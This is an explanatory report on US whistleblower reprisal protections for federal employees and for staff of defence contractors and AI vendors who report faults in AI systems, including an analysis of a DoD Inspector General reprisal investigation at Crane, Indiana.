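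Short appointments also reduce the value of winning. The Veterans Affairs fellow needed more than five years just to establish that the MSPB must hear his case. A two-year appointment would have ended long before then, and the agency could argue that back pay should stop on the day the appointment would have expired. The MSPB has accepted that refusing to extend a temporary appointment can be a personnel action, so a fellow can complain about that too.

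Former employees and job applicants can also bring complaints, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Whistleblower Protection Act (WPA)*. But in October 2025 the Federal Circuit upheld a ruling that the statute did not protect a former DoD employee against actions taken after her termination. Some "fellows" receive a stipend through an outside organisation and are not federal employees, so the civilian statute may not cover them.

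### OSC and the MSPB in 2025 and 2026

President Trump fired the heads of both offices in February 2025. Hampton Dellinger, the Special Counsel at OSC, sued but dropped his case after losing an early ruling. Paul Ingrassia, the first nominee to replace him, withdrew because of opposition in the Senate, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Nominates Baldis to Replace Fired US Special Counsel* (2026). OSC had no permanent head until the Senate confirmed Charles Baldis on 7 August 2026. He had worked there since April 2025, according to the Office of Special Counsel's *Senate Confirms Charles Baldis as Special Counsel of OSC* (2026). In *OSC delivered record results for federal employees in fiscal 2026*, Baldis claims some of the strongest results in the agency's history, despite a shutdown that sent its staff home for 43 days. He is describing his own agency, so this is weak evidence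 of how complainants fared.

Trump fired Cathy Harris, a Democratic member of the MSPB. The Board needs two of its three members to decide cases, and it could not do so from April 2025 until James Woodruff joined on 28 October, according to MSPB's *Board Members*. Administrative judges kept hearing cases, but employees and agencies who wanted the Board to review a decision had to wait. Mondaq puts the backlog at about 1,300 petitions on 1 September 2025.

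The Board still has only two members, both Republicans. Woodruff has been chairman since August 2026, with Henry Kerner as vice chairman. FedManager's *Senate Confirms Key Positions at MSPB, OSC, FLRA, and Other Agencies* notes that no more than two members may belong to the same party, so Trump can't fill the third seat with another Republican.

With two members, the Board can't decide a case if either steps aside. FedSmith's *What Federal Employees Need to Know as MSPB Recusals Undermine Review Process* (2026) counts more than 140 recusals by 9 April 2026. Kerner, who once ran OSC, accounted for over 100 and Woodruff for about 30. Woodruff has stepped aside from matters involving DoD and Veterans Affairs because he used to work there. An AI tester at DoD who loses before an administrative judge could easily find that the Board can't decide her appeal. Under the Board's regulations, the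 judge's decision normally becomes final if the members can't form a majority, so she would lose one level of review but could still go to court.

The President can now probably fire the people who decide these cases at will. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled in *Trump v. Slaughter* that Congress could not limit his power to remove members of the Federal Trade Commission. The ruling formally concerned only that commission, but the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that similar protections at other agencies are on "precarious legal footing". The next day the Court declined to hear Harris's case (Jarvis, *Justices Won't Hear MSPB Case After Slaughter Decision*, 2026), which left in place an appeals court decision upholding her dismissal.

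Wagner (2026), in *OPM finalizes rules expanding its power over RIFs, employee appeals*, also reported on regulations that move several types of appeal from the MSPB to the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets personnel policy for the government. The individual appeal for whistleblowers comes from a statute, so OPM shouldn't be able to move it by regulation alone.

### Schedule Policy/Career

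Some civilians can no longer use OSC or the MSPB for a reprisal complaint. In February 2026 OPM issued a final rule creating Schedule Policy/Career, a category for career employees in jobs that influence policy. They become "at-will" employees, whom an agency can dismiss without the usual procedures. OPM estimated that the rule would affect about 50,000 people, with the President deciding which jobs to include (Federal News Network, *Trump administration advances plan to strip job protections from career federal employees*, 2026). By June, the government had reclassified nearly 8,000 (Federal News Network, *OPM details changes for federal employees in Schedule Policy/Career*, 2026). More may follow, as agencies had begun by August to advertise jobs as in the category or due to join it (Wagner, *Federal job listings provide clues for next set of Schedule P/C conversions*, 2026).

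Each agency must now set up its own procedure for these employees' reprisal complaints. OPM's optional template gives the decision to the agency's general counsel (its chief lawyer, who may be a political appointee) or an equivalent official, according to National Law Review's *The Fox is Now Guarding the Hen House* (2026), an opinion piece that strongly opposes the rule. FedScoop's *Roughly 50,000 could lose federal workforce protections under new OPM rule* reported that OPM says the rule protects whistleblowers and that OPM will check agencies' compliance. But that protection is much weaker if the accused agency decides whether reprisal occurred.

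OPM officials also say that these employees can still sue over retaliation in federal district court. It isn't clear how much that would help a whistleblower, because Congress has generally sent civil servants' reprisal claims through OSC and the MSPB.

An official who writes DoD's policy on testing autonomous weapons is a more obvious candidate for Schedule Policy/Career than someone who runs the tests. But either could lose protection after making a disclosure, because 5 U.S.C. 2302 doesn't cover an employee whose job was in an excluded policy category before the personnel action, even if it wasn't when she made the disclosure. She could report a fault in March, be moved into Schedule Policy/Career in June and lose her job in September without access to OSC. She might argue that the reclassification was itself a reprisal, but OPM says employees can't challenge reclassification.

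Opponents are challenging the rule in court. In one case, *GAP v. U.S. Office of Personnel Management*, Justice Connection argued in a brief filed in late October 2026 that the rule would let agencies fire career employees for their political beliefs (Justice Connection, 2026, *OPM’s Schedule P/C Rule Would Undermine Federal Employees’ Constitutional Rights*).

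## What protects the employees of defence contractors and AI vendors?

An engineer at a company that sells AI to the military can sue her employer in federal court and ask for a jury if her reprisal complaint to an IG fails or stalls, a right that civil servants and service members normally lack. The right comes from 10 U.S.C. 4701, which applies to DoD and NASA contracts, and from 41 U.S.C. 4712, a nearly identical law for other agencies. But both laws are stricter than the civil service statute about whom she can tell, and they cover most kinds of wrongdoing only if it relates to a government contract. The contract requirement is awkward for staff at AI companies, who may be worried about a model that the company sells to everyone.

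### Which employers the laws cover

Section 4701 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code applies to contractors, subcontractors, grantees, subgrantees and personal services contractors. It can therefore protect someone at a start-up that labels drone images for a larger defence firm, or a researcher in a university laboratory with a DoD grant. The employee doesn't have to work on the contract herself.

Section 4712 of Title 41 of the U.S. Code (*Public Contracts*) lists the same employers. Since December 2024, the head of DoD or NASA has had to notify the complainant of the decision in writing within 30 days of the IG's report, but Section 4712 has no such requirement.

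A company usually can't defend a reprisal by saying that its customer asked for it. Suppose the engineer's test results embarrass a DoD programme manager, who asks the company to take her off the project. The company breaks the law if it agrees, unless the manager had the authority to give the instruction and left the company no choice. Since December 2022, the agency head has also been able to consider disciplining the manager.

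Neither law applies to intelligence agencies, including those inside DoD. They also exclude a disclosure by an employee of an intelligence agency's contractor if it relates to an intelligence agency's activity or if the employee discovered the problem while doing contract work for one. Suppose a company sells the same vehicle-recognition software to the Army and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency. An engineer who finds a fault while testing it for the Army can use section 4701, but if she finds it while testing for the intelligence agency, she has to use the separate intelligence statute.

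### Whom the employee can tell

The Park Police chief made a protected disclosure by talking to a newspaper. A contractor's employee can't do that under these laws, because her report has to go to one of seven kinds of recipient:

- a Member of Congress or a representative of a congressional committee;
- an Inspector General;
- the Government Accountability Office;
- a federal employee responsible for overseeing or managing the contract;
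- an authorised official of the Department of Justice or another law enforcement agency;
- a court or grand jury;
- a manager or other employee of the company who has the responsibility to investigate, discover or address misconduct.

These laws do not protect an engineer for posting her results online or signing an open letter. Giving evidence of a contractor's misconduct in a legal proceeding about waste, fraud or abuse on a contract automatically counts as a disclosure.

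Many people raise a problem inside their company first, so the last item on the list matters a lot. A compliance officer clearly qualifies. The head of an AI lab's safety team is a harder case, because that person's job is to look for faults in models, and the company could argue that a fault isn't misconduct. An employee who raises a problem with the safety head would be sensible to copy the report to the compliance office.

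The DoD OIG has read the list narrowly before. The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group that campaigns for whistleblowers, describes one case in *DoD IG Narrowing Whistleblower Protections*. John Edwards, who worked for the contractor SAIC, learned in 2010 of possible overbilling by colleagues. He told senior managers, who did nothing, and then two DoD officials. One, by POGO's account, had management duties on the contract, and the other supervised the official who monitored it. SAIC took Edwards off all his projects and dismissed him by the end of 2011.

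The DoD OIG rejected Edwards's complaint because it regarded neither official as an authorised recipient. POGO argued that the office had misread "oversight or management" as "oversight and management". Congress added company managers to the list of authorised recipients in 2013, so Edwards's first report would have a better chance of being protected today. An engineer can avoid a dispute over who counts as an authorised recipient by also sending her report to an IG.

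### The timetable

Suppose a defence contractor demotes the engineer on 1 February 2027, and she complains to the DoD OIG on 1 March. The deadlines under section 4701, which are the same under section 4712, would work out like this:

| Step | Time limit | In this example |
|---|---|---|
| She files a complaint with the IG | Three years from the reprisal | By 1 February 2030 |
| The IG reports, or closes the complaint without investigating | 180 days from receiving the complaint | By 28 August 2027 |
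| The IG takes longer, if she agrees | Up to 180 more days | By 24 February 2028 |
| The agency head orders or denies relief | 30 days from receiving the IG's report | By 27 September 2027, if the IG took 180 days |
| She gains the right to sue | When the agency head denies relief, or after 210 days without an order (after an extension, 30 days from its end) | 27 September 2027, or 25 March 2028 after a full extension |
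| She files the lawsuit | Two years from gaining the right | By 27 September 2029, or 25 March 2030 after a full extension |

The IG must investigate unless the complaint is frivolous, does not allege a prohibited reprisal, or repeats a matter already addressed in another proceeding that the complainant started. An engineer who first sues under state law may therefore lose her chance of a federal investigation.

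An IG can miss these deadlines by years. The Department of Energy's *In the Matter of Stephen Christopher* (2026) decided a complaint under section 4712 from a records manager at a nuclear waste site in New Mexico. TFE, a subcontractor, hired him in October 2019. He soon warned his managers that staff had been destroying records without the required approval. On 8 January 2020 he emailed them a list of what he had reported to the department's OIG and the National Archives. TFE put him on leave the next day and later dismissed him. He had first gone to the OIG in December 2019, but it did not issue its report until June 2026. The department ruled in his favour on 3 September, ten weeks after the report.

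A delay like that could cause someone to lose the right to sue. Read literally, the statute says the engineer's right to sue begins no later than 390 days after her complaint and expires two years after it begins, even if the IG is still working. If she waits six years for a favourable report and the agency head then denies relief, she may be too late. She could argue that the denial starts a new two-year period, but suing within the original two years would be much safer.

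Christopher said he had also told a government official about "significant violations" at a meeting. The official remembered only a complaint that one employee was incompetent, and Christopher conceded that he hadn't explained how the man's conduct broke the regulations. The department found that he had not proved a disclosure at that meeting, but it accepted that his email of 21 October 2019 about the missing approval had disclosed a violation. An AI tester who tells a contracting officer only that the project's chief scientist is careless could have the same problem. Her complaint is more likely to count as a disclosure if she says which test he skipped and which rule required it.

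### What the employee can win

Besides reinstatement and compensation, the agency head can order the company to stop the reprisal, restore the engineer's benefits, and pay for her lawyers and expert witnesses. Paying for experts is useful in an AI case because someone who can explain a model's error rates to a jury may be expensive. If the company ignores the order, the agency head must sue to enforce it, and the engineer can sue too. The court can then punish the company with exemplary damages as well as compensating her. The company has 60 days to challenge the order in a federal appeals court, but it must obey in the meantime unless the court suspends the order.

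If the engineer sues because the agency head denied relief or didn't decide in time, the court decides the case afresh, and either side can ask for a jury. The IG's findings and the agency head's denial are both admissible as evidence, so a bad result at the first stage can be used against her in court. She can't sign away any of these rights in an employment contract.

### When does a violation relate to the contract?

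A favourable IG report doesn't guarantee success in court either, as Sana Kappouta found. She was a linguist in Baghdad, working on a DoD contract held by Valiant. In December 2017 a drunk colleague shoved her at the US embassy bar. She was reluctant to report it, but embassy security officers and a Valiant manager pressed her to, and the manager assured her that nobody would retaliate. Valiant then tried to transfer her to Basra because of her report, and fired her after she initially refused to go and complained to Army officials.

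The DoD OIG found in her favour and recommended that Valiant reinstate her, but she lost her lawsuit. In *Sana Kappouta v. Valiant Integrated Services* (2023), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, accepted that she had plausibly alleged punishment for her report, but held that the report did not qualify for protection. Under section 4701, a violation of law has to be "related to" a DoD contract. The court interpreted this to mean that the violation must relate to the purpose of the contract or affect the services that the contractor provides to DoD. Kappouta's job was to provide language services, and the shove was unrelated to those services.

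She pointed to clauses in the contract that required Valiant to prevent crime and report improper conduct. The court thought this argument went too far, since it would turn any quarrel between a contractor's employees into a protected disclosure. It cited a case in which a judge had found that reports of persistent sexual harassment did not relate to a contract for security services. It contrasted both disputes with a case it considered an appropriate use of the law, in which employees of the contractor ManTech had warned that the company was deliberately underestimating labour costs to win contracts.

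The court also applied the disinterested-observer test to the link with the contract. It called the standard "a relatively forgiving one" but found that Kappouta didn't meet it, though it conceded that Valiant's actions might have been "unwise or unjust".

An employee's claim can also fail when it clearly concerns a government contract. Bloomberg Law's *Olympus Defeats Retaliation Suit by VA Contracts Whistleblower* (2026) reports that Paul Lisenby, an executive, said the medical technology company Olympus fired him for drawing attention to mismanagement of its Veterans Affairs contracts. In February 2026 a federal judge in Pennsylvania dismissed his suit because he had not alleged an objectively reasonable belief that the mismanagement was gross. The court had dismissed an earlier suit of his about a year before.

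The VA fellow did better with the same kind of allegation, partly because he had measured the delays the claims-processing tool caused. An AI vendor employee who thinks the company is mismanaging a contract would do well to collect similar figures before reporting it.

### AI companies as defence contractors

In August 2026, DoD added OpenAI's ChatGPT and Starshield AI's Grok to GenAI.mil, its platform for commercial AI models, which already offered Google's Gemini. DoD designed the platform for more than 3 million service members, civilian employees and contractors, according to *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026).

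Anthropic's Claude was supposed to join them. In March it was the only frontier model on DoD's classified systems, according to AFP's *Anthropic takes Trump administration to court over Pentagon row* (2026). But Anthropic refused to let DoD use it for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, and DoD designated the company a "supply-chain risk". A federal district judge ruled in late August that the designation was illegal, Vincent reported.

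Section 4701 may not cover everyone at these companies. DoD often buys new technology through "other transaction" agreements, which are exempt from many procurement rules, and it used one for its $200 million award to OpenAI in June 2025. The law that authorises these agreements describes them as transactions "other than contracts, cooperative agreements, and grants". Section 4701 protects employees of contractors and grantees, and defines a contract only as one "awarded by the head of an agency".

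A company with no other federal business could therefore argue that it isn't a contractor. An employee could reply that an other transaction agreement is a binding contract in the ordinary sense, and that Congress wanted to protect people who report misuse of defence money. Her case would be stronger if her company also had a conventional DoD contract, which is worth checking before she relies on the law.

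No published ruling seems to apply these statutes to a warning about a general-purpose AI model. The analysis below is therefore based on the statutes' text and on *Kappouta*, which binds the federal trial courts in California, where OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have their headquarters.

An OpenAI employee would have a strong disclosure if she discovered that the military version of ChatGPT invents quantities when it summarises supply records. DoD wants the product for logistics, among other things, so the fault plainly affects a service to DoD. She may also have evidence of a violation of law if the company left the failures out of a test report that the contract required.

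Now suppose she discovers that the company cut short its safety tests on the public version of ChatGPT, contrary to its own published policy. A company policy probably isn't a "law, rule, or regulation", and the public product isn't a service to DoD.

She might reply that both versions use the same underlying model, so a fault in one is a fault in the other. That is reasonable, but it could make nearly everything an AI lab does relate to its DoD contract, and the Ninth Circuit has already rejected one argument for being that broad. She needs a more specific link to the contract, such as a term that requires the missing tests or an example of the fault in the military version. She should include it in her original report, because a court will ask what she disclosed and what she reasonably believed at the time.

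Warnings about danger may be different, because section 4701 doesn't require them to relate to a contract. If an employee of a DoD contractor shows a compliance officer that the company's public chatbot gives working instructions for making a nerve agent, the law could protect her even though DoD has nothing to do with the problem. *Kappouta* doesn't settle this, because the court interpreted only the words about violations of law. A court may hesitate to let a law about defence contracts cover every safety warning at a large technology company, but the text supports her claim.

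A recent lawsuit against xAI, which developed Grok, involves both kinds of warning. Law360's *Former XAI Engineer Says He Was Fired Over Safety Warnings* reports that a former engineer sued in California state court in June 2026. According to Financial Express' *Is Grok unsafe?*, the engineer, Devin Kim, had warned executives that releasing Grok without proper guardrails "virtually guaranteed" that it would promote discrimination and share instructions for weapons of mass destruction. Kim says that co-founder Jimmy Ba fired him in September 2025 before he could present his safety findings to his team. The companies had not commented when Financial Express published its report.

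Kim sued under California's whistleblower law. Under section 4701, his complaints about discrimination and inadequate testing would probably fail unless he could connect them to a DoD contract. The warning about weapons could count as a disclosure of danger, but he would need evidence that the danger was specific. Transcripts of Grok giving usable instructions would be much stronger evidence than a prediction that it would give them.

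An employee who objects to the DoD contract itself has even less protection. AFP reported that Caitlin Kalinowski, a robotics manager at OpenAI, resigned in March 2026 over the company's agreement with DoD, partly because she was concerned about surveillance of Americans. If OpenAI had fired her for voicing her concerns, section 4701 probably wouldn't have helped, since she was disagreeing with a business decision. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later said that the company would amend the contract to rule out domestic surveillance of Americans. By contrast, an employee who found evidence that DoD was using the model for that anyway could report an abuse of authority relating to the contract, and perhaps a violation of law.

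### Two lawsuits against defence AI companies

Rhombus Power, a Californian company, sells software that it says can predict world events. Its chief executive claimed that it had forecast Russia's invasion of Ukraine months ahead, "almost to the day". In October 2026, POGO's *How DOD Insiders Opened Doors for a Firm Selling ‘Predictive’ AI* drew on emails, military assessments and interviews with former employees and officials, and reported that the company often failed to deliver what it had advertised.

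POGO also reported on *Woodall v. Rhombus Power*, a lawsuit that former vice president Douglas Woodall filed in the summer. He accuses the company of failing to report foreign contacts and of mishandling classified information to "falsely inflate" what its products could do when it sold them overseas. A spokesperson told POGO that an outside law firm had investigated and found no evidence to support his allegations.

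Even if Woodall proved all of these allegations, they would not be enough for a reprisal case under section 4701. A complainant must also show that he told someone on the list and that the company punished him for it, and he must go to the IG before suing. It also matters whether the alleged wrongdoing relates to a DoD contract. Mishandling classified information that a company holds for its DoD work probably does, though the law's exception for intelligence agencies could apply if the information came from one of them. Exaggerating a product to a foreign buyer may not. The connection would be easier to show if the US government was paying, and POGO says that American taxpayers financed one of Rhombus's foreign sales.

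The other lawsuit concerns Shield AI, a defence technology company. Brewer (2026) reported in *Shield AI Worker Alleges Data Fraud, 'Sexual Violence' By Exec* that an employee sued in a Texas federal court in May 2026. He alleges that the company committed data fraud, allowed an executive to commit sexual violence, and retaliated against him for speaking up. The sexual violence allegation is at least as serious as the data fraud allegation, but under the *Kappouta* test, probably only the data fraud would relate to a DoD contract, and only if the data related to what the company was selling to DoD. An employee in this position should report the two matters separately and ask a lawyer about employment discrimination law for the sexual violence report.

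### The False Claims Act

An employee whose company has cheated the government may also be able to use the False Claims Act, which lets a private person sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the money, usually 15 to 25 per cent if the Department of Justice takes over the case and 25 to 30 per cent if it doesn't. The company can owe three times the government's loss, plus penalties. So if a vendor lied about a model's accuracy and the government lost $10 million, the whistleblower's share of $30 million in damages could be $4.5 million or more. The Act also forbids retaliation against employees, contractors and agents who try to stop such fraud. Anyone who suffers retaliation has three years to sue, doesn't have to go to an IG first, and can win reinstatement and double back pay. Law360's *DOJ's Deloitte, Lockheed DEI Deals Stress Whistleblower Role* describes recent settlements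 with Deloitte and Lockheed Martin, over their diversity practices, that began with whistleblowers' suits. But the Act only covers fraud, so an engineer can't use it against a company that sold DoD a dangerous model and was honest about the danger.

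## How does an Inspector General's office investigate a reprisal complaint?

Investigators in an IG's office question both sides under oath and compare their accounts with emails and personnel records. They then ask whether a protected disclosure contributed to the action against the complainant and, if it did, whether the employer would have taken the same action anyway. The accused can reply to a preliminary report before the office sends its final report to the official who decides on a remedy.

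The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Whistleblower Reprisal Investigation Goldbelt Integrated Logistics Services, LLC, Crane, Indiana* (March 2026) is a good example, although it doesn't involve AI. It concerns a technician who calibrated measuring instruments at a Navy laboratory. A government official there asked his employer, a contractor, to remove him, and it dismissed him the next day. The engineer who tests drone-footage software could lose her job in the same way if her results embarrassed a DoD programme manager.

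There may be no example closer to AI work. The Defense Department's Office of Inspector General now also publishes as the DoW Office of Inspector General. Judging by their summaries, none of its reports from February 2025 to September 2026 is about an AI system, and the latest reprisal report is about a golf course.

### The removal at Crane

In March 2023 one of the technician's co-workers complained to a Navy IG that the official had recommended a "buddy" to a contractor for a job. The co-worker complained again that month, alleging that the official had sworn at him and told him to start looking for other work, and named the technician as a witness. The laboratory's commanding officer asked its internal investigations office to look into the official's conduct.

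The technician told that office that he had heard the official screaming at staff. He also said that someone had felt obliged to hire a person the official wanted, who had no degree or experience in calibration. The technician was working for a different contractor at the time. Goldbelt Integrated Logistics Services became his employer in July, and his job there ended in less than a month.

| Date | Event |
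|---|---|
| 4 May 2023 | The technician gives evidence about the official |
| 26 July 2023 | The official emails Goldbelt, requesting the removal of the technician and his co-worker |
| 27 July 2023 | Goldbelt dismisses both men |
| 3 November 2023 | The technician complains to the DoD Hotline |
| 19 November 2025 | The DoD OIG sends its preliminary report to the official and Goldbelt |
| 3 December 2025 | The official replies |
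| 16 December 2025 | Goldbelt replies |
| 19 March 2026 | The DoD OIG releases its final report |

The final report came out 867 days after the complaint, far beyond even the extended statutory limit of 360.

### From the hotline to an investigation

Hotline staff pass a reprisal complaint to the office's reprisal investigators, who normally start by asking whether the allegations, if true, would amount to reprisal. They check which statute covers the complainant, who received the disclosure, and whether the employer acted against the complainant afterwards. They may ask the complainant for missing details. If the alleged facts couldn't amount to reprisal, the office dismisses the complaint without interviewing the people accused.

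A short complaint can pass the initial screening. The technician alleged that the official "had Goldbelt terminate [him]" because he had witnessed the official's illegal actions and the Navy's investigators had interviewed him. That allegation covers the disclosure, who received it, the punishment and the connection between them. An engineer could cover the same points in a few lines by stating what she reported about the software, to whom and when, and what her manager then did.

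The case number begins with 6 November 2023, the Monday after the technician complained, so the office seems to have logged his complaint promptly. Intake may have changed since then. By November 2025, Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth had begun overhauling the office, and House Oversight Democrats (2025) wrote to him asking for documents about the overhaul.

If both sides agree, they can also try mediation, in which a neutral person helps them negotiate a settlement. This could suit an engineer who mainly wants compensation and a decent reference, since she might otherwise wait years for a finding. But a settlement usually leaves no public finding of retaliation, and the company can settle without fixing the software. The Goldbelt report contains no sign that the parties tried mediation.

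If the office accepts the complaint and the parties don't settle, investigators collect evidence. In the Goldbelt case, they interviewed the technician, the official, four Goldbelt managers and ten other witnesses, all under oath or affirmation. They also read emails, personnel records, time cards, contracts and the report of the Navy's own inquiry. During this stage, the office usually refuses to tell outsiders whether an investigation exists.

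### Stage one: did the disclosure contribute?

In the first stage, the office determines whether a preponderance of the evidence shows that the complainant made a protected disclosure, that he suffered an adverse action, and that the disclosure was a contributing factor in that action. If the evidence fails to show any one of these, the office finds no reprisal and does not proceed to the next stage.

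The technician had not cited any law when he gave evidence, so the investigators looked for the rules that matched his account. They found a DoD instruction that prohibits harassment and a procurement rule against using a contract to obtain staff whom the government should hire directly. They also decided that the Navy's investigations office was an authorised recipient because it supports a Navy IG.

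This was more generous than the Department of Energy's approach to the records manager in New Mexico, who failed to prove he had made a disclosure at a meeting, partly because he hadn't explained which rule his colleague broke. The technician had given much more detail, which probably helped. An engineer who describes a skipped test precisely might therefore be protected even if she doesn't know that a directive required it, but she'd be unwise to rely on an investigator to find the directive.

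The office counted two adverse actions, the technician's dismissal and the official's email. The statute lists dismissal. The email qualified because it caused the technician to lose his job, and an email with that effect "might well dissuade a reasonable employee" from making a disclosure. Treating the email as a separate action allowed the office to make a finding against the official as well as the company.

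Investigators can establish that a disclosure was a contributing factor in the action against a worker by showing that the official knew about the disclosure and acted soon afterwards. The official said he hadn't known who took part in the Navy inquiry until it was over. But on 22 May 2023, when the Navy's investigators asked him about shouting at the co-worker, he replied "I'll bet you that that came from" one of the two men. Four days later he wrote in an email that the technician was "actively participating and assisting" his co-worker in "the Disruption". He asked Goldbelt to remove both men 83 days after the technician gave evidence, which the office considered close enough in time.

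A manager's correct guess about who made a disclosure can be good evidence that he knew. For example, if a manager receives an anonymous report about a model's error rate and remarks that only one person on the team could have run those tests, he would have trouble claiming later that he didn't know who wrote it.

### Stage two: would it have happened anyway?

After the first stage, the office treats the action as reprisal unless there is clear and convincing evidence that it would have happened without the disclosure. The office weighs three factors together: how strong the evidence is for the stated reasons, whether the people involved had a motive to retaliate, and how they treated similar employees who hadn't disclosed anything. The MSPB uses nearly the same factors for civil servants.

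The official's stated reasons were partly true. He said that the technician did poor work, behaved unprofessionally and made colleagues want to leave. In May 2022, an auditor had caught the technician calibrating a pressure gauge without proper safety glasses, which led to a shutdown of the work area. One colleague called his work "absolutely horrible". The technician admitted that he had searched online for information about new colleagues a few times and discussed the results at work.

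The official said that some colleagues wanted to leave because of the technician. One of these colleagues, who thought the technician's work was horrible, denied it and said he had never heard anyone say that. His denial is persuasive because he plainly had no wish to help the technician.

The official had also handled the removal in an unusual way. He knew that complaints about a contractor's staff were supposed to go through the contracting officer's representative, the government employee who monitors the contract. He told the DoD OIG that he must have spoken to her before sending the email. She had been on leave, and after the dismissals she asked both the government side and Goldbelt what had happened.

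The official had a strong motive for reprisal because the technician's evidence contributed to an inquiry that ended with the official's removal from what his supervisor called his "dream job". His treatment of other workers did not help his case either. These two men were the only people he had ever asked Goldbelt's managers to remove, and he regarded both as troublemakers who filed complaints.

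The burden of proof probably made a difference. If the technician had needed to prove that he would have kept his job if he had not given evidence, the audit and his habit of researching colleagues would have badly weakened his case. The official and Goldbelt lost because the record left serious doubt that his job would have ended anyway. This should encourage an engineer with mixed performance reviews. A service member may not have the same advantage, because the statute that covers service members has no equivalent clause.

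### The cat's paw

The finding against Goldbelt is harder to justify than the one against the official. The co-worker said that he had told three people at the company, including its president, about an investigation. The DoD OIG nevertheless concluded that Goldbelt's managers probably didn't know that the technician had given evidence, and if they didn't know, they could hardly have wanted to punish him for it.

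The office relied on a legal theory called the "cat's paw", which applies when a manager with no grudge against a worker punishes him because someone who does have one has influenced her. The name comes from a fable in which a monkey persuades a cat to pull chestnuts out of a fire. The best-known case is *Staub v. Proctor Hospital* (2011). A hospital fired an Army reservist after supervisors hostile to his military service made accusations against him, and the Supreme Court held that the hospital could be liable even if the person who fired him wasn't hostile.

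To apply the theory, the DoD OIG asked whether the official had a retaliatory motive, whether he acted on it to bring about the dismissal, and whether his act was a proximate (sufficiently direct) cause. Much of the evidence on causation came from the company's managers, who told investigators that no specific incident had led to the dismissal and that the official's written request was the key factor.

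Goldbelt had also been willing to keep the technician. In June its operations director told the official that the company had retained all the existing staff. When the official's side complained about the quality of the technician's work, the director replied that Goldbelt had a good training programme and that he could assess the technician's skills himself. In July another Goldbelt representative told the official that the company couldn't discipline the technician for things he had already been disciplined for before it took over. According to this representative, the official was adamant, and the representative eventually told him the decision was his. The company already knew about the safety glasses because the technician had mentioned them in his job interview.

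Goldbelt's other possible defence was that the official had given it a binding order within his authority. But under the contract, only the contracting officer could change the terms. The company was not to comply with other officials' requests for changes unless the contracting officer had signed them or the contract gave specific authority. Goldbelt's general counsel said the official "wasn't telling us we had to do it". The company's president and operations director believed the official had the authority, while its head of human resources thought that technically he didn't.

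The DoD Office of Inspector General's press release on the case misleadingly says the official "directed" and "ordered" the removal, but the finding against Goldbelt depends partly on his email having been a request that the company could refuse.

Goldbelt objected that the office had stretched the cat's paw theory too far. In *Staub* and the other case the office cited, the person with the grudge and the person who made the decision worked for the same organisation. Goldbelt knew of no case in which the person with the grudge worked for a customer, and it called the finding a "novel extension of law" that the office had no power to make. The office replied that most cat's paw cases do involve two people from the same organisation, but that the theory doesn't require it.

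That reply doesn't really answer the objection. In *Staub*, the Supreme Court reasoned that a supervisor acts as the employer's agent, so the employer is responsible when the supervisor's malice gets someone fired. But a Navy official isn't Goldbelt's agent. The office has a better argument in section 4701 itself, which forbids a contractor to carry out a reprisal even at a DoD official's request. That rule would achieve very little if a company could avoid it by not asking why the official wanted someone gone. Goldbelt could answer that the law covers only what a company does "as a reprisal", and that the company itself wasn't retaliating. It isn't obvious which side a court would take.

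An engineer can rely less on this theory if she tells her own company about her disclosure in writing. If the customer then asks for her removal, her managers can't say they had no idea why. But anyone at the company inclined to retaliate will also know about the disclosure.

### The replies to the preliminary report

The accused can see the office's preliminary conclusions and argue against them. At Crane, the official argued that the technician wasn't credible and that the two men had a long history of frivolous complaints. The office pointed out that the Navy's inquiry had substantiated the hiring allegation the technician gave evidence about, and that other witnesses had supported his account of how the official treated staff.

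Goldbelt cited *Kappouta*, the Ninth Circuit case about the linguist in Baghdad, and argued that rules on harassment and hiring had nothing to do with calibrating instruments. The office answered with the technician's evidence about the new employee who had no experience in calibration. The staff's ability to do the work affects the value of the services DoD pays for, so this part of his evidence related to the contract. The office didn't try to show that the screaming was also related to the contract. If the technician had talked only about the screaming, Goldbelt's argument would have been much stronger.

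Goldbelt also dismissed his account of the hiring as hearsay, because he was repeating what someone else had told him. The office held that this was irrelevant, since the question was whether he reasonably believed there had been a violation. This standard helps AI workers, who often learn about a problem from a colleague on another team. If an evaluation lead tells an engineer that he invented the test scores and she reports it, she may be protected even though she never saw the data.

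Neither reply changed the office's conclusions.

### The remedies

The DoD OIG recommended that the Secretary of the Navy direct officials to order Goldbelt to:

- take action to undo the reprisal;
- pay the technician compensatory damages, including back pay, and give him the benefits he would otherwise have received;
- pay the costs he had reasonably incurred in bringing the complaint, including lawyers' fees.

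It also recommended that the Navy consider disciplining or correcting the official. The recommendations don't expressly mention reinstatement, though the office had recommended it for Kappouta.

It is unclear whether the Navy acted on any of this. A decision was due in the spring of 2026 under the statute's 30-day limit. The recommendations on pay cover only the technician. His co-worker had filed a separate reprisal complaint in March 2023, four months before Goldbelt dismissed him, and the published report doesn't give its outcome.

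### What happens to the original warning

The Navy's investigations office examined whether the official had bullied people or interfered in hiring. It found that he had created an improper employer-employee relationship with contractor staff, and it referred the allegation of a hostile work environment to lawyers. The DoD OIG's investigators did not have to decide whether the allegations were true, but they used the Navy's findings as evidence of the official's motive. If the Navy had cleared the official, the technician could still have won, as long as his belief was reasonable.

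For an engineer who wants someone to examine the software, what matters is how the IG's office handles her original warning.

The hotline often refers an allegation to the military service or agency concerned, which investigates and reports back. This is a reasonable way to handle a complaint about one official's behaviour. The inquiry at Crane found against the official even though the laboratory's own commander had ordered it. Referral is less reassuring when the complaint is about software that the whole command wants to use, because the people who understand the software best may also have chosen it.

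The IG's office can also examine the programme itself through an audit, which follows formal government auditing standards, or through an evaluation, a more flexible review of how well something works. In September 2025 the DoD Office of Inspector General announced an evaluation of how effectively the command that processes military recruits had developed and implemented AI for medical prescreening. A worker who thought the software was rejecting healthy recruits would want this kind of review. But an IG decides which evaluations to open, and nobody has a right to one. Service members who allege reprisal are in a better position, because the IG must follow up their original report.

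An evaluation may not change anything quickly. The DoW Office of Inspector General's *Follow-up Evaluation on Artificial Intelligence Recommendations* (2026), announced on 29 June, will check on earlier AI recommendations that are still open. The office's memo lists the evaluations they came from, including a classified August 2023 report on how defence intelligence agencies use human language technology, software that processes speech and text.

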